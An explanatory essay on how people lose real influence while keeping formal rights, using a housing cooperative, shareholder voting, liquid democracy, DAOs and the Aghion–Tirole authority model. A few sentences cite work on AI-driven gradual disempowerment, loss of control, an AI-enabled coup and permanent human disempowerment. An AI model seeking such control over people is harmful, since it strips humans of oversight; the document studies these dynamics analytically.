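# Disempowerment by delegation when one actor controls the resources

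## Having a right to decide and having control

Disempowerment by delegation happens when people lose influence while keeping all their formal rights. One actor comes to control the money, the information or the means of carrying out decisions, and the others gradually stop keeping track of those decisions and using their own powers. Economists and political scientists have described versions of this in companies, government agencies and states, and AI researchers now ask whether it could happen to most of humanity. A housing cooperative can illustrate the process on a small scale.

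### A cooperative with a capable manager

Suppose that 1,000 members own their buildings jointly, under ordinary rules close to those in the *Co-operative housing guide* from CMHC, the Canadian government's housing agency. Each member has one vote, the directors answer to the members, and surpluses often go into a reserve. The members settle policy and the budget at an annual meeting, and they can hold special meetings on the board's performance.

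The volunteer board hires a manager because it is tired of arranging repairs. The manager sets up the accounts, chooses the contractors and builds up the reserve fund. Ten years later, only the manager fully understands the accounts, the roofers and lift engineers deal only with the manager, and the reserve can pay for major repairs without a special levy on the members. The levy was the only item that drew a large crowd to the annual meeting, and attendance has fallen from 400 to 60. The board approves whatever the manager proposes, although every member still has a vote and nobody has broken a rule.

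The manager is the *central actor*, meaning the person, firm, state body or group that holds most of the resources on which a set of decisions depends. *Delegation* means letting another party decide on one's behalf. The members delegated openly when their board hired the manager, and they have continued to delegate, without passing a resolution, by staying at home. *Engagement* is the work of learning about decisions, checking them and using one's powers over them, which the members have stopped doing.

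*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide or to overrule, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens, whoever holds the right. In the cooperative, the members and their board have the formal authority and the manager has most of the real authority. This gap is not alarming in itself, since every employer who trusts a good accountant is in the same position. The narrower term *practical disempowerment* means a lasting fall in people's ability to affect decisions that matter to them while their formal rights stay the same.

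*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for something different. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. This term concerns how things turn out for a person in a given situation, and it can apply to someone whose capacities are undamaged, whereas practical disempowerment concerns the capacity itself. Under both ideas, losing a skill need not mean losing power. The paper gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The same is true of members who have forgotten how to bleed a radiator, but probably not of members who can no longer read their own accounts.

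### The process, step by step

1. **Resources concentrate.** Each transfer has a good reason behind it. One list of contractors is cheaper to run than ten, and a large reserve is prudent.

2. **Engaging pays less.** A member who wants to check the roofing contract must now ask for the papers, learn how the manager arranges them and find out what a roof ought to cost. If the contract is $50,000 too dear, that member's share of the loss is $50. This link is a matter of incentive. The member could do the work, and it is not worth the evenings.

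3. **People understand less.** Members who do not look do not learn. The retired bookkeeper who used to chair the finance committee moves away and nobody takes the post. What began as incentive turns into a matter of ability, because after some years even a member with a strong reason to look cannot make sense of the figures.

4. **They can do less.** The members may still dismiss the manager. But they do not know which contracts would lapse, who else has the passwords, or whether the lifts would run on Monday. Dismissal would now hurt them more than it would hurt the manager, so the threat of it carries little weight. This link is one of ability.

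5. **The centre gains more.** When a new problem comes up, the board hands it to the only person able to deal with it, and the process starts again from a higher level. Incentives work on the manager's side too. A manager who can pay for repairs out of the reserve has no levy to get through a meeting, and so has less reason to explain anything.

What members expect to happen can deter them at any of these points. Say a member challenges the lift contract and loses by 52 votes to 8. The others in the hall then expect less from a challenge, and the next person with a complaint only discusses it in private. This can happen before anyone has lost any skill, and the expectation can be mistaken. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, discusses people who hold back because they anticipate how a powerful party would react, and notes that misplaced fear sometimes leads them to anticipate wrongly.

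It matters which kind of link is responsible, because some take longer to reverse than others. Members will start attending again quite soon if the stakes rise, and one well-attended meeting may be enough to correct a false belief that a challenge would be hopeless. But training people to run a finance committee takes much longer.

The sequence doesn't require bad intent, and no part of it is inevitable. One stubborn member who reads the accounts can delay it for years. Two papers on AI describe a similar process on a larger scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as, in part, a build-up of local and often rational delegations. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that lose some capacity for judgement each time they bypass people, even though those people keep their votes throughout.

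### Who holds the last word

Real authority can collect at the centre in two quite different settings.

When the centre has the right to overrule the people under it, they sometimes stop trying. Suppose each building in the cooperative has a repairs committee that may propose work, and the manager may reject its proposals. One committee spends six evenings comparing boilers. The manager, who knows the market better, orders a different one. After this has happened twice, the committee only reports that the boiler is broken. It may still propose a replacement, but its members have stopped doing the work that gave their proposals any weight. The report later discusses Aghion and Tirole's formal model of how a well-informed superior discourages initiative in this way.

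In other cases many people hold the right to overrule an informed delegate, but the delegate ends up deciding, as happens between the membership as a whole and the manager. Someone who has formal authority but knows little about the options does better to approve the delegate's proposal than to risk picking something worse, provided that the two parties' aims do not conflict too badly. Aghion and Tirole describe whole chains of such relationships, in which shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They add that each owner gains less from intervening when several owners share the benefits. A membership of a thousand is a rather extreme case. Birchall (2017) writes in *The Governance of Large Co-operative Businesses* that ambitious managers can capture consumer cooperatives, whose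 members often have only a slight tie to the business, "sometimes without the members even noticing".

The repairs committee withdraws because its work comes to nothing, whereas ordinary members withdraw because checking on the manager would be a large burden for each of them and mostly benefit other people. But one manager can be both the committees' superior and the members' delegate. Each withdrawal then makes the other worse, because the committees were where members used to learn how the buildings work.

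### Neighbouring cases

In a **seizure of power**, such as a coup, somebody takes control against resistance or before resistance can form. The manager took only what the board handed over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly distinguishes an AI-enabled coup from the concentration of power that follows when citizens' labour loses its value. The United States Congress is a borderline case. Williams begins an essay on whether Congress has given power away to the presidency in fields besides war and spending by remarking that congressional power is "rarely taken by force, and almost always given away". When a president sends troops without asking Congress, and Congress controls the money but raises no objection, the president has seized power and Congress has also delegated it.

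**Removal of rights.** Disfranchisement changes the rules about who may decide. The borderline here is a rule that leaves the vote alone and makes it unusable. According to CMHC, cooperatives often set the quorum for a meeting at half the members plus one, and may set it higher for special meetings. Suppose that the cooperative has worked with a quorum of 50 and the board raises it to 501. Every member keeps a vote, and with 60 people in the hall no meeting is valid. The new rule comes close to removing a right, though it would do little harm in a cooperative whose members still came. (The philosopher Adam Bales uses the word "disenfranchisement" differently. For Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, it is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation, whatever happens to anyone's ballot.)

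Deception differs from disengagement because deceived members act on false beliefs. Members who have merely disengaged may have no beliefs about the roofing contract, and the true figures may be available to anyone who asks. Cases where leaders stay silent fall somewhere between the two. When the British cooperative societies United and Norwest merged in 1991, their chief executives were able to claim £5.4 million on retirement instead of the anticipated £1.4 million, and Birchall records that they had not informed their boards of the arrangements. Whether to call that concealment or to blame boards that had stopped asking depends on what answer a director would have got by asking directly.

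Most delegation is an ordinary and sensible division of labour, and a later section covers when it is sensible. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good, without disempowering anyone.

ExxonMobil's voting program for small shareholders is harder to classify. It lets them give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. According to BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders*, holders can opt out at any time and override the instruction on any proposal, and they receive a reminder every year. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter 'Self-Interested' Voting Program* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 shareholders, who together own over 3% of the shares, had enrolled by March 2026. But the only instruction available favours the board, which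 shareholder votes exist to check. The New York City Comptroller's Office proposed adding independent options, and the proposal received 23.5% support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). The program looks like a division of labour for holders who would notice an objectionable vote and intervene, but it is aimed at people who seldom vote, many of whom presumably would not notice.

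### Lost, or only unused

An empty hall proves little. Lukes insists that power is a capacity, and that neither the use of it nor the resources behind it are the same thing. A thousand members who never oppose the manager may have all the power they ever had, if the manager keeps the contracts honest because they could. (On resources, Dowding is less strict: reading power off resources need not be a fallacy if one measures them properly, which for a reserve fund would mean comparing it with what the members could raise themselves.)

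Weingast and Moran met the same difficulty in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), when they studied how Congress oversees the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and antitrust agency. Congress held few hearings, gave appointments and budgets only cursory attention, and often knew little about what its agencies did. This is equally consistent with an agency that is out of control and with one so responsive that Congress doesn't need to step in.

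An observer first needs a decision on which informed members would want one thing and the manager another. The observer can then watch whether the manager's conduct changes when the members' wishes do. Weingast and Moran used this test, comparing the mix of cases that the commission brought with the political leanings of the senators who oversaw it. In the cooperative, young families might move in and want a playground where the manager plans parking. If the playground appears in the next budget without anyone attending a meeting, that is some sign of control, though not conclusive. Terry Moe objects, according to the summary at adambrown.info, that this line of work explains how control might operate without proving that it does. A manager may also give way out of kindness. Birchall quotes the official inquiry into the collapse of Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders,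 as finding the board open to their pressure "only at its discretion". Such concessions do not count as control, so the observer has to look for cases in which the manager lost something by giving way.

An actual challenge is better evidence of whether members still have control. Habitat Magazine describes a Harlem housing cooperative whose members elected three new directors at a special meeting. The old board's faction sued to undo the election and lost on every claim, and the court noted that nobody had voted to keep them. However passive the members had been before, they had not lost their power. The case of the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, a Canadian grain farmers' cooperative, is less clear. In Birchall's account, its managers came to know far more than its board, and the directors lacked "the ability or the willingness" to challenge them. That wording leaves open whether the directors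 had lost their power or just weren't using it.

Members rarely challenge a manager, so judging whether they have control usually means asking whether they would have got a different outcome if they had wanted one and had spent a bearable amount of time and money on it. Lukes distinguishes what an agent can do in exactly the present circumstances from what it can do across a range of circumstances. Members who could remove the manager only if a whistleblower happened to bring them the accounts have very little of the second ability. Lukes also says a group has power only if its members can overcome their coordination problems, so a thousand members with valid votes may have no power if the manager has the only mailing list.

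Mistaken expectations are the hardest case. If each member stays at home because they believe the rest will too, each is right about the others, and no challenge can succeed while the belief lasts. It seems best to say that the members have lost their power during that time, even though a single full meeting would restore it.

Practical disempowerment has to last, but it need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter standard for the permanent disempowerment of humanity: people must have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. If the cooperative needs five years to train a treasurer and find a second firm of roofers, its members can recover, but they will not control their own buildings during that time.

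## Why people stop studying decisions they cannot change

The cooperative's members stopped checking the roofing contract because the work was not worth their evenings. Economists call this *rational ignorance*, which means not learning about a decision because the expected benefit to oneself does not justify the time and effort. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the argument its standard form in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He argued that a sensible person keeps acquiring political information only while the next piece is worth more than the effort of finding and absorbing it.

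Information helps a voter choose the party that would serve them better, but that choice benefits them only if their vote decides the election, which almost never happens in a large electorate. Downs concluded that most citizens should learn no more about politics than they pick up without trying from the radio, the newspaper at the barber's and talk with colleagues, however much they stand to lose under a bad government.

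Downs allowed for exceptions. People may enjoy being well informed, or expect an election so close that one vote could settle it. They may also want information to sway other voters or lobby the government. The stubborn member who reads the accounts for pleasure is one exception. The manager is another, because someone who can already sway a meeting gains far more from knowing the figures than someone with a single vote. If Downs is right, people who already have influence will tend to be better informed than those who don't.

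### What an informed vote is worth

The argument fits on one line:

value of an informed vote = (chance of being pivotal × personal gain) − cost of learning

A *pivotal vote* is a vote that changes the outcome. Suppose the cooperative must choose between two roofing bids, and the better bid would save every member £1,000. One member is deciding whether to study the bids. The other 1,000 voters have not studied them, and each votes as if tossing a fair coin. The member's vote is pivotal only if the others split exactly 500 to 500. The chance of that is the number of ways to pick 500 people out of 1,000, divided by 2 to the power of 1,000, which is about 2.5%. The informed vote is therefore worth about £25, before subtracting the effort of studying the bids.

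Even that figure somewhat overstates the value of studying the bids, because a member who voted without reading them would still pick the better one half the time. Reading them therefore adds only £12.50. Some members would give up an evening for that amount, but many would not.

The £25 also leaves out the benefit to the other 1,000 members. If all 1,001 members save £1,000 when the better bid wins, one member's evening of reading has an expected value of about £25,000 to the cooperative, and the reader gets a thousandth of it. People who share in a benefit whether or not they help to produce it have a reason to leave the work to others, which is called *free riding*. Downs made this point about informed electorates, and the economist Mancur Olson made it about groups in general in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that self-interested people would not organise to pursue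 a common interest unless their group was quite small or something such as coercion made them contribute. As the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts, it was then widely assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it.

People would still free ride even if one person's effort were certain to succeed. Suppose a surveyor's report costs £2,000, would settle the matter beyond doubt, and would save the members about £1 million between them. No single member would pay £2,000 to save £1,000, but three members could share the bill and each come out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the trouble that subgroups like this one run into. In a deal between two people, one can refuse to go on if the other does not contribute. The three members cannot make that threat, because to punish the other 998 they would have to accept the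 bad roof themselves. The roofer with the higher bid would not need partners and would keep the whole overcharge.

### What a fixed block does

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 other voters, who might be staff living in the buildings and their relatives, always follow the manager's recommendation. The manager recommends the more expensive bid. For the member's vote to decide the outcome, the remaining 950 must split 500 against the manager and 450 for, which is 25 votes from an even split. The chance of this falls to about 0.7%, and the value of an informed vote falls to £7.

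If 100 voters form a block, one more vote decides the outcome only if the other 900 split 500 to 400 against the block. The typical spread (one standard deviation) in 900 coin tosses is only 15 heads, so a result 50 away from even is very rare. The chance is about 0.01%, so an informed vote is worth 10 pence, even though nobody has threatened anyone and nine-tenths of the other voters are still uncommitted.

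Most people would not go out to vote for 10 pence. Suppose only 30% of the 900 vote, or 270 people. The total is then 370 votes and a majority is 186, so the block needs 86 of the 270 to side with it. That is 32%, compared with 45% when everyone votes. The member's chance of casting the deciding vote drops below one in a billion. If turnout among the 900 fell below about 11%, the block would have a majority alone. At a meeting of 60 people, like the cooperative's annual meeting after ten years, 31 votes are enough.

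Without a block, low turnout would correct itself. If only 300 of 1,000 coin-tossing members voted, each would have a 4.6% chance of being pivotal. That chance is worth £46, which should bring some of the others back. With a block of 100, each person who stays away instead makes the next person's vote worth less, so the combination of apathy and a dependable block seems to cause the lasting damage.

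### How much depends on the coin toss

Coin tossing is a fair model of voters who know nothing and do not talk to each other. But most voters lean the same way because they hear the same news. If each of the 1,000 voters independently favoured one bid with a probability of 55%, the chance of a tie would be about 0.02% even without a block. A slight lean that everybody knows about therefore makes voting nearly as pointless as a block of 100 does.

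But usually nobody knows the lean exactly. Suppose the voters share a leaning towards the manager's bid that is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The table compares this with the coin toss, showing a voter's chance of being pivotal and what an informed vote is worth with £1,000 at stake.

| Situation | Fair coin tosses | Shared but unknown leaning |
|---|---|---|
| No block, all 1,000 vote | 2.5% (£25) | 0.5% (£5) |
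| Block of 50, all vote | 0.7% (£7) | 0.5% (£5) |
| Block of 100, all vote | 0.01% (10p) | 0.6% (£5.50) |
| Block of 100, 30% of the others vote | under one in a billion (nothing) | 0.004% (4p) |

The collapse from £25 to 10 pence therefore depends heavily on the coin-toss assumption. When opinion is uncertain, a block of 100 hardly matters at full turnout, because the other voters may well lean against the manager by enough to offset it. The damage from low turnout depends less on the assumption. With only 270 others voting, more than two-thirds of them would have to oppose the manager to offset the block, which is more than anyone expected. In very large electorates, the coin-toss assumption instead overstates the chance that a single vote is decisive. With a million voters, it gives a chance of about 800 in a million, compared with five in a million when the electorate's leaning is unknown.

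*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) offers some evidence on how people vote in practice. It analysed 6,517 proposals on the online platform of the German Pirate Party, a small party that campaigned for internet freedom, and compared two standard measures of voting power: the Banzhaf index, which assumes that voters decide independently, and the Shapley index, which assumes that they share a common leaning. The Shapley index was clearly better at predicting who could have decided a vote. Voters also approved about 70% of the proposals put to them, well above the 50% expected if they voted at random, and only one proposal ended in a tie.

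### Shareholders

Shareholders are a good test of the argument because they vote and have money at stake, but can very rarely change a result. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that large American companies had so many small owners that none had much reason to supervise the managers, who came to control the company while owning little of it. They classified 44% of the 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by their managers.

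Small shareholders still mostly do not vote. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025) covers the accounts at American banks and brokers for which Broadridge processes shareholder ballots, and Morrison (2025) summarizes its main figures in *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends*. Private individuals voted 28% of their shares in the 2025 season, the lowest level in nine years. Institutions such as pension funds and fund managers voted 76.6%, a ten-year low. Individuals held 29% of the shares, so they cast only about 13% of the votes. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that individuals held 6 billion more shares in 2026 than the year before and voted 2 billion more. That is a third of the added shares, compared with the 28% voted in 2025, so their turnout probably rose slightly.

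Downs would predict the gap between the two groups, because an institution with 2% of a company has far more to gain from a good decision than someone with 50 shares. But many institutions also have legal duties to their clients that push them to vote regardless of what they stand to gain, so the gap isn't clean evidence for his explanation.

Indian companies often have a fixed block of votes because their promoters, the legal term for founders and others in control, hold large stakes. Tiwari (2026), in *Institutional dissent at Nifty 50 firms falls sharply in April-September*, reports that 98% of the 1,514 resolutions that institutions heavily opposed over six months still passed, which the data provider attributes to the promoters' shareholdings. Removing the block may not change much by itself. Deals between a company and its related parties now need approval from a majority of the minority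 shareholders, and only 1% of those resolutions failed. Perhaps companies no longer propose deals that the minority would reject, or perhaps the minority does not look closely.

### Index funds and the offer to hand votes back

Someone who owns shares through an index fund, which holds every company in a market index, usually has no vote in those companies. The fund manager votes instead. Vanguard alone owns a stake in virtually every listed American company, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025). The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. They thought the figure could reach 40% within two decades.

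Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index-fund managers of this size have little reason to study every decision, even though their votes are often pivotal. A manager earns a fee, which is a tiny percentage of the assets. With a fee of 0.05%, oversight that adds $1 million to the value of a holding brings in an extra $500 a year. A small shareholder has too little chance of being pivotal. Delegating to a larger voter solves that half of Downs's problem but brings back the other half, because the fund manager gains too little personally from studying the decision. Bebchuk and Hirst add that index-fund managers have reasons of their own to defer to company executives.

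Fund companies have begun to offer *pass-through voting*, which lets investors direct how the fund votes their portion of its shares. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400. Vanguard (2026) announced that participants in its program had risen from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. Some of that growth presumably came from the Vanguard 500 Index Fund, which was due to join the program in 2026.

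Nearly 22 million investors with about $4 trillion are eligible, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page, so still only about 2% of the investors and 4% of the money take part. Participants choose a general policy once and the fund applies it, so they do not study individual decisions. Weighted by assets, 38% chose to vote with company boards and 28% chose the fund's own policy. Pass-through voting makes it easier to participate but does not make anyone's vote more likely to matter. The sixfold growth suggests that a few people will use a power if using it takes ten minutes.

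Making voting easier can also enlarge a block of votes committed in advance to one side. ExxonMobil, for example, lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. The company reports that individuals own roughly 40% of its shares and that 75% of them have not usually voted (Wilson, 2026, *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*). The 3% of shares enrolled by March 2026 would make up about 5% of the votes cast if the company's institutions vote as often as most do. The standing instructions counted in favour of moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where the governor has said that the law is designed to make suing directors harder. ExxonMobil (2026) later announced that shareholders had approved the move. The block may not have decided the outcome, since other shareholders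 may have supported the move by a wide margin.

More companies may now follow, because on October 8, 2026 staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that federal voting rules allow a company to offer support for the board as the only standing instruction. Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026) sets out the guidance, which also allows a company to offer instructions that follow a third party's advice.

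Some observers doubt that shareholder votes are becoming more concentrated. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), who advise companies on shareholder votes, argue in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that the old voting blocs are breaking up and that results have become harder to predict. If they are right, a shareholder's vote at a contested meeting is now more likely to decide the result, and shareholders have more reason to study what they are voting on.

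### The Pirate Party's super-voters

Shareholders mostly delegate by default, whereas people in a *liquid democracy* choose to delegate and can take their vote back at any time. Each member can vote directly or give their vote to another member, who can pass it on along with any other votes they have received. The German Pirate Party adopted a liquid democracy platform, LiquidFeedback, in 2010. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and they could see how their delegate had voted.

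Votes still became concentrated among a few members. Kling and colleagues counted 13,836 users and 14,964 delegations between 2010 and 2013, and only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations. The distribution became more unequal over time, as mutual delegation gave way to delegation to *super-voters*, who did not delegate back. The best-known super-voter was a linguistics professor in Bamberg. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) quotes a *Der Spiegel* report that his "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office.

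The super-voters' use of this power is more reassuring. Kling and colleagues subtracted all the delegated votes and found that 84.9% of the results stayed the same. When super-voters could reverse a majority, they did so about one time in three. One possible reason is that everybody could see their votes and withdraw a delegation at once. However, some of the people who delegated would otherwise have voted themselves, and nobody knows how, so subtracting the delegated votes doesn't show exactly what would have happened without delegation. Before the delegation, delegates and the people they represented had voted the same way only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

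The super-voters did affect engagement. After a party congress in 2011, members argued over whether such a system was democratic, and many became inactive. It is hard to tell whether they had realized that their votes no longer counted or were just tired of the argument, and activity would have fallen after the congress anyway. Resignation of this sort is a different cause from rational ignorance, though both would produce the same fall in activity.

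### Token holders who trade their votes away

A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a blockchain project owned by token holders, who vote on its software and funds, normally with one vote per token. Many set out to run without managers. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts the funds of the major DAOs at over $8 billion and typical participation at around 5% of the tokens in circulation. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), voters who each held more than 5% of the total vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions.

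The most detailed recent study, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), covers 48 large DAOs. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register before they vote, and holders in those DAOs had registered an average of 21% of eligible tokens.

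Apathy explains only part of this. Many tokens are held on exchanges or in lending schemes, where their owners often cannot register them to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, more tokens were held this way than were registered to vote. These owners have lost the vote because of how the system works, which is closer to a removal of rights than to disengagement. But many of them chose to put their tokens there to earn a return, and losing the vote did not stop them.

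An arrangement at four of the DAOs shows this trade more clearly. Curve, a currency-trading project, gives the most votes and the largest share of profits to token holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Most people do not want to tie up their money for that long, so a firm called Convex locks the tokens for them, passes on the profits minus a fee, and gives them a substitute token they can sell at any time. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53% of the voting power in Curve. Similar firms have 57% and 65% in two other projects.

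The holders gave up these votes willingly, and nobody deceived them. They had a financial interest in how the projects were run, but they traded their votes for the ability to sell quickly. That is about what one would expect if each of them valued the vote at pennies. The trade is hard to undo because Convex does not give the original token back. A holder who wants to vote again has to sell the substitute on the market, often at a large discount.

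Inactive holders can still return when they notice a threat. At a DAO called Indexed Finance, a hostile proposal nearly passed because so few people were voting. The inactive holders still had enough votes to defeat it, but they did so only at the last minute, after a prominent member who was paying attention raised the alarm.

### People vote anyway

An obvious objection to Downs is that millions of people vote in elections they have almost no chance of deciding. If they cared only about the personal gain in his formula, they would stay at home. Larcinese observes in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters* that the theory can then explain voting and the supply of political news only as a matter of taste, which in effect leaves both unexplained.

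People may vote without studying the issues partly because they vote out of duty, or because their neighbours do, and neither motive requires them to read anything. Rational ignorance is mostly a theory of why voters stay uninformed, so high turnout does little to refute it.

The objection has more force if people vote partly for the sake of others. Suppose the member in the roofing example cares about each neighbour a hundredth as much as about themselves. The 1,000 neighbours' savings then count for another £10,000, and an informed vote is worth about £280 instead of £25, enough to justify several evenings of study. Even slight concern for others makes a large difference in a large group, because the number of people who benefit grows with the number of voters. But for the member who faces a block of 100 under the coin-toss assumption, an informed vote would still be worth little more than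 £1, so even a fairly generous person would have reason to spend the evening on something else.

### Voting by cues

People can also vote well while knowing little. Downs himself argued that voters save effort by judging parties on their ideologies instead of comparing policies, and that this works because a party that keeps departing from its ideology loses their trust. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia tested the idea on five competing, complicated car insurance proposals on California's 1988 ballot. Lupia compared voters in Los Angeles County who knew the details with voters who did not. Those who knew few details but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like the well informed.

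This seriously limits the argument from ignorance. If one reliable cue is enough, learning takes almost no effort, and it may not matter that nobody reads the bids. But voters need to know where the source of the cue stands. Californians could guess what the insurers wanted and vote for or against it. In the cooperative, the manager's recommendation would be just as useful to members who knew the manager was friendly with one of the roofers, but it would mislead members who thought the manager was neutral.

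Cues also have to come from more than one source. Downs pointed out that people trying to persuade will supply only the facts that help their case, and can steer uncertain voters this way without lying. Where a central actor is the only one who can afford to study the question, it will also supply most of the cues. ExxonMobil's standing instruction amounts to a cue of this kind that takes very little effort to follow.

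### When delegation improves decisions

If some members know more than others, letting those who know more decide may produce better results than a vote of everyone. The Pirate Party's delegates were at least more active than most users, with the median delegate having voted 64 times, compared with 8 for the median user.

Delegation is dangerous when one delegate collects too many votes. Suppose one of two roofing bids is better, and each of a cooperative's 1,001 members, voting independently, has a 52% chance of picking it. Their errors largely cancel out, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 70% of the time, the cooperative is right only 70% of the time, even though every member chose someone better informed. If they spread their votes evenly over 99 delegates who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of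 the time.

In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2018), the computer scientists Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia model people who delegate only to acquaintances more competent than themselves. They proved that if each person looks only at their own acquaintances, no rule for delegating can both improve on direct voting in some groups and guarantee not to do appreciably worse in others. A rule that also limits how many votes one delegate may hold can do both under certain conditions. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes a later result by Caragiannis and Micha that in some cases delegation does much worse than either direct voting or a single dictator. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) cites further work that found poor accuracy when voters act strategically.

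These results assume that the question has a right answer and that voters' errors are independent. If members all get their facts from the manager, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the majority will lose much of its advantage over the expert. The theorems also do not cover conflicts of interest, which matter a lot when the delegate is a board or a company selling a service.

Within those limits, they give a reason to care how widely people spread their delegations. Most of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied let a holder delegate to only one account, and delegation tended to concentrate power further. In Gitcoin, a project that funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest holders voting directly. The one exception was 0x Protocol, where holders can divide their votes among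 several delegates and delegation left power less concentrated than direct voting did.

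## How a well-informed centre discourages everyone else

The cooperative's repairs committee stopped comparing boilers because the better-informed manager kept overruling them. Their reason differs from that of a shareholder with 50 shares, who ignores a merger because one small vote will not decide it. The committee has only a few members, a better boiler would benefit their own building, and their choice would go through if the manager did nothing. Aghion and Tirole modelled this kind of relationship in 1997. In their model, either side of the same hierarchy can hold most of the real authority, depending on how easily the person at the top can find things out.

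### The model

A *principal* (the boss) and an *agent* (the subordinate) must choose one project out of at least three, or do nothing. All the projects look alike at the start, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. Each side can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The boss's effort, E, is the probability that the boss learns every project's value, and the subordinate's effort, e, is the same probability for the subordinate. Someone whose search fails learns nothing. Effort has a private cost, g_P(E) for the boss and g_A(e) for the subordinate, and each further bit of effort costs more than the last.

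The boss gets a benefit of B from their own favourite project, and the subordinate gets b from theirs. On average, the boss gets αB from the subordinate's favourite, and the subordinate gets βb from the boss's. The *congruence parameters* α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two sides' interests match. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering and each side values only one of them, so α = β = 0.5 means they want the same one half the time.

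Suppose the boss has formal authority. A boss who knows the options picks the boss's own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. A boss who knows nothing *rubber-stamps* the recommendation, which is worth αB on average, and the subordinate then has the real authority. If neither side knows anything, they do nothing. The payoffs are therefore:

boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

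Each side raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of a little more effort, this gives two conditions:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The second condition explains why the committee gave up. What the subordinate learns matters only if the boss has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, but the subordinate has to put in the effort of searching every time. If the boss knows the answer nine times out of ten, nine-tenths of the subordinate's discoveries make no difference, so the subordinate searches less. The first condition then gives the boss a reason to search more, because the subordinate is less likely to make a useful recommendation. That discourages the subordinate further, and this continues until neither has a reason to change how much they search.

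If the boss hands over formal authority, a subordinate who knows the options makes the choice, and the boss's knowledge counts only when the subordinate has none. The conditions become:

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

Aghion and Tirole show that when a boss lets a subordinate choose the project, the subordinate works harder and the boss less hard. The boss gains the subordinate's initiative but loses control over which project is chosen.

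### One hierarchy, two ways to lose control

Let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.5, and let an effort of x reduce either side's payoff by 1.25x²/2. With the boss in charge, the conditions are 1 − 0.5e = 1.25E and 1 − E = 1.25e, which give E = 0.71 for the boss and e = 0.24 for the subordinate. The boss knows the options three times as often as the subordinate, although they are equally capable and have the same amount at stake. They differ only in formal authority, and if the boss delegates it, the two figures swap.

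In this example the boss would be worse off delegating, with a payoff of 0.39 instead of 0.43. If α and β were both 0.9, the boss would do better by delegating, with a payoff of 0.56 instead of 0.51, because the subordinate's favourite would be nearly as good for the boss as the boss's own.

In the next table, the boss is still in charge, and the only change is a lower or higher number in place of the 1.25 in the boss's cost of finding things out.

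| | Low cost (1.05) | Equal cost (1.25) | High cost (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss's effort, E | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Subordinate's effort, e | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Boss rubber-stamps a proposal | 0.5% | 7% | 60% |
| Neither knows, so they do nothing | 7% | 22% | 26% |
| Boss rejects a proposal for a different project | 3% | 8% | 5% |

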